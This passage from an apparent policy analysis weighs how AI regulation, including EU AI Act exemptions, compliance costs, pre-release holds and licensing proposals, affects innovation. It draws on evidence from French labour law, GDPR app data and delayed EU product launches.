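The same problem arises inside AI companies, where one model may help design its successor and also answer the staff's legal questions. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that internal use brings a model under the Act unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. According to Apollo Research, the earlier work, from planning and experiments to the last stage of training, would still be exempt, so the Act would barely regulate how a model is built.

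### How a rule about release reaches research

AI researchers usually publish their code and models with their papers, but the EU AI Act's exemptions cover this poorly. Suppose a university team trains a model that scores video job interviews, then puts it online for anyone to download, as leading conferences encourage. The Act exempts the training and experiments. But Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the release may count as placing the model on the market, because the Act's definition includes free supply. The separate open-source exemption wouldn't help, since it excludes high-risk uses such as recruitment. Once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the team might have to manage the model's risks for years after publishing the paper.

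The team could reply that the definition covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". That answer seems good for a university but weaker for a large company's research laboratory. Wernick and Meding want legislators to change the Act to settle the matter. Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, reports that stakeholders have also asked for clearer guidance on the exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products.

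A hold on release also delays revenue and what developers learn from users. Customers find faults that testers didn't anticipate, and their complaints help improve the next version. Academics who study released models, including those who look for safety problems, have to wait too.

While a model's release is on hold, the developer's own researchers can keep using it. They can also run experiments on some of the computing power that would have served customers. A short hold may therefore slow outside research more than the developer's own.

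### French factories and Android apps

Economists have few direct measurements of how AI rules affect innovation, so both sides of the debate borrow evidence from other fields. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, studies French labour law, which becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees and must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. If these duties discourage growth, firms just below the threshold should innovate less, since a successful invention would push them over it.

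The data fit this prediction. The share of innovating firms drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ in other ways, so the economists also studied how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Most innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The economists used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

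California's frontier law has thresholds that could have a similar effect. A company might stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations or hesitate to grow past $500 million in revenue. The 5.7% figure is weak evidence about AI safety rules, because it measures the effect of a bundle of employment duties that apply to every kind of business. Aghion and colleagues also cite research on American states that found more innovation where the law protected workers from dismissal, so labour rules don't all have the same effect.

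The same study found that the French rules reduced only incremental patents, which is more encouraging for frontier research. A firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to attempt a major innovation. A review before release could easily have the opposite effect and hold back the most novel work. The first medical device of its type waits longer for FDA approval than later ones, and a model with new abilities would probably take longer to test too.

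*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a far larger effect among phone apps. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. After the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the arrival of new ones fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to attract 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much. This suggests that the missing apps included future successes as well as failures, because developers can't tell in advance which apps people will like. The paper estimates a long-run loss of 32% in consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay.

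Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was clearing out its store at the time. Google had announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store was subject to the same law but had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes as an explanation but thought the timing didn't fit. They also acknowledge that the law's worldwide reach makes it hard to find apps it didn't affect.

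Given this critique, we can't safely blame the GDPR for the loss of a third of all apps. The critique applies less to the study's survey of 650 German developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers may exaggerate the burden of a law they dislike, but Google's purge can't explain these answers.

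The GDPR imposes continuing duties on millions of small products and doesn't make anyone wait for permission, so it is a poor guide to how a pre-deployment review would affect about five frontier developers. It is a better guide for companies like the maker of the CV screener Shortlist, for which a fixed cost can determine whether a product is worth selling.

### The price of compliance

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the rules for general-purpose models. The group, which campaigned for strict rules, based its estimate on the European Parliament's demanding draft and assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three months, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. For high-risk products, the most useful figures come from the Brussels think tank CEPS, which estimated the cost of the Commission's 2021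 proposal. The last row applies the CEPS figures to the company in Ghent.

| Product | Estimated cost of compliance | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with 10^24 operations | About €0.8 million | €61 million invested in the model | 1.34% |
| Model trained with 10^26 operations | About €1.4 million | €2.0 billion invested in the model | 0.07% |
| Shortlist, if its maker has no quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year | Annual turnover of €8 million | 2.4% to 4.1%, then 0.9% a year |

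These sums are tiny for a frontier developer, and they stay small under more thorough testing. A review by six people over 20 days for each of four kinds of risk would take 480 working days. At the top salary that The Future Society assumes, about €425,000 a year, the review would cost less than €1 million. The group concluded that stricter rules would not hinder innovation, but its figures don't support this conclusion because they leave out losses from delay.

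In 2021 the Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the AI Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It used CEPS's estimate that compliance adds up to 17% to the cost of an AI system, and apparently applied it to all spending on AI. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk, and that the 17% applies only to companies that do none of the required work already.

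The early estimates also assumed that companies would know what the law required. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the legislators admit in its preamble that late standards and unprepared national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected". Companies had to pay lawyers to guess at requirements that a standard would have specified. Nobody seems to have measured this extra cost. The European Commission promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), but that figure covers its whole package of digital reforms. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the estimates behind the package "overly simplistic and one-sided".

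### Late launches in Europe

Companies have also kept AI products out of the EU for months or years.

| Product | First launch in the US | Launch in the EU | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
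| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation |

Opponents of the AI Act often cite these cases, but all of them happened before its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Bard was late because Ireland's data protection authority wanted more information about privacy. Apple said that rules on opening its system to competitors could weaken its users' security. When a product is late for several reasons, a company also has an interest in blaming the law.

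The delays show that an unclear general law can delay a product for as long as a formal review does. Bard's four-month delay is within the two to six months that a full filing takes in China. Meta waited the longest, about 18 months, though no licence was involved. A regulator with published tests and a deadline might have been quicker.

Most of these delays affected customers but not research, because the companies kept developing the products elsewhere. Meta's development was also affected, because the Irish authority asked the company to stop training its models on Europeans' public posts. The Llama licence hurt European programmers and start-ups that wanted to build on the model.

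### What a 30-day hold might cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $5.5 billion every 30 days, as Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. Suppose that a new model would bring in 40% of revenue in its first month, or $2.2 billion, and that a 30-day hold on its release would lose the company only a quarter of that, because most of those customers would keep paying for the previous model. The hold would then cost about $550 million, though both percentages are guesses. If competitors could release their models during the hold, customers might leave and the loss could approach the full $2.2 billion.

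This loss is several hundred times the cost of the testing itself, but only about 3% of one quarter's revenue, which might postpone some research but would hardly stop it. The loss also wouldn't simply repeat with every model. If a regulator held every release for 30 days, each model would arrive a month late but also stay on sale a month longer, because its successor would be late too.

A bad release can cost more than a hold. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. The next table shows how much a hold would have to reduce the chance of an incident to be worth $550 million. It values a human life at $13 million, roughly the figure US agencies use.

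| Incident | Assumed loss | Reduction in its probability that would justify the hold |
|---|---|---|
| A software failure like CrowdStrike's | $5.4 billion | 10 percentage points |
| An attack that disables infrastructure across a country | $100 billion | 0.55 percentage points |
| A pandemic that kills a million people | $13 trillion | 0.004 percentage points, or about 1 in 24,000 |

It is hard to justify holding every release for a month to prevent ordinary software failures. Few models carry a 10% risk of a failure as large as CrowdStrike's, and CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending its update to a few customers first, which takes hours or days. The case for the hold depends almost entirely on rare disasters, whose probability nobody can measure well. People should support it if they think reviews would prevent one pandemic per 10,000 releases, but not if they think the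 figure is one per million.

The comparison is also rough because a developer's lost revenue isn't the same as society's loss. If its customers buy from a competitor, the revenue just goes to another company. But a doctor or engineer who has to use a weaker model for a month may lose more than the subscription price.

The developer bears most of the cost of a hold, but most of the harm from a disaster falls on other people, so a developer that weighs only its own interests will test too little. It does have some reason to be careful, because on the same assumptions a forced withdrawal of 18 days, like the one in June, would cost it about $330 million, before counting any loss of customer confidence.

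### Permission or freedom by default

Licensing entered the debate on frontier models largely through *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly, and that a developer can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model. They therefore considered self-regulation only a first step. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release or even the development of frontier models.

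Later supporters have gone further. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026), a briefing for British politicians, recommends that the UK AI Security Institute evaluate all models before release and have the power to delay or block them, so that companies aren't "marking their own homework". Anthropic wants the US government to have a similar power.

In *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies, unless somebody can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, through lawsuits, consumer protection law and better habits. He also argues that when regulators plan for the worst case, they prevent the best one, and that nobody notices the loss because the products were never made.

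Thierer's principle makes an exception for serious harm, so the two sides disagree less about values than about who has to provide the evidence and when. His approach works well where people can correct a mistake afterwards, as with a chatbot that gives bad travel advice. It works much worse if the first clear evidence of harm is an epidemic, or if the developer has already published the model's weights. Licensing, by contrast, treats a harmless new version like a dangerous one until someone has reviewed it, and the public seldom hears about the benefits this delays.

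A third group wants rules that become stricter as models become more capable. In a December 2026 white paper, Microsoft called for legal limits on the most dangerous abilities, government evaluation of advanced models and graduated safeguards on AI that does AI research. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wrote that governments will need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, according to Newsweek.

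Holding only the models that cross a danger threshold would delay fewer releases than holding every model. If only one release in five crossed it, the other four could go on sale without a wait. But officials would first have to measure ability quickly and correctly, which is becoming harder. Developers would also have a strong incentive to score just below the threshold, much as some French firms stay just under 50 employees to avoid the rules that apply at that size.

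### China, large firms and public trust

Competition with China is a better argument against limits on research than against a short hold on release. During a hold, an American company can still use its new model to build the next one, and the government may have access to the model, so the company falls behind only in sales. A cap on the computing power used for research, which California's SB 27 would allow, could reduce America's technical lead unless China accepted a similar limit.

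A 30-day American hold would be shorter than the wait for a Chinese filing, but it could still be more burdensome if it applied to every new version. While an American model was on hold, a customer in Brazil or India could switch to a Chinese open-weight model, which needs no filing for use abroad, and might not switch back.

Critics also say that strict rules protect large firms from new competitors. The compliance estimates partly support this, since fixed costs take up a share of the budget almost 20 times as large for the smaller model as for the frontier model. But compliance is hardly a barrier to newcomers at the frontier, where it adds €1.4 million to the €2 billion a company needs for a model.

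Waiting is a more serious disadvantage. Anthropic can sell its previous model during a hold, while a start-up whose only product is on hold has nothing to sell and still has to pay its staff. If it spends $20 million a month, a 30-day hold uses up $20 million of its investors' money, and a six-month queue $120 million. Exempting small developers would solve this, but some of them may build dangerous models as training becomes cheaper. It would be safer to review a company's first model before an established competitor's next one.

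Few large firms appear to want strict rules as a way to burden newcomers, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. But OpenAI later supported lighter state laws, which suggests that a company may well welcome a rule that costs it little and burdens a newcomer.

Supporters of regulation answer that rules can also help innovation by building trust. The Future Society reports the concern that unpredictable general-purpose models could stifle the businesses that build on them. That is plausible, because Shortlist's maker would find it easier to sell to a cautious employer if an independent tester had checked the model it rents. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer, told Newsweek that public trust in AI had fallen "perhaps to an all-time low". But direct evidence that safety rules increase the use of AI is hard to find. The closest parallel is the British financial sandbox, where the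 evidence on investment is mixed. A rule that people regard as a formality might not increase trust.

Rules may also change what researchers work on. Aghion and colleagues found that the French labour rules shifted innovation towards labour-saving inventions, presumably because employing people had become more expensive. By the same logic, a law that kept unsafe models off the market would make safety research more profitable. The effect depends on what the law requires, because companies will pay for research that helps them meet the requirement, whether that is a high score on a fixed set of questions or evidence that a model behaves the same when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

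A hold on a model's release could help safety research more directly if the law gave independent researchers access to the model during the hold. Otherwise they would have to wait for the release, as customers do, and would lose a month in which they might find a fault before it reached the public.
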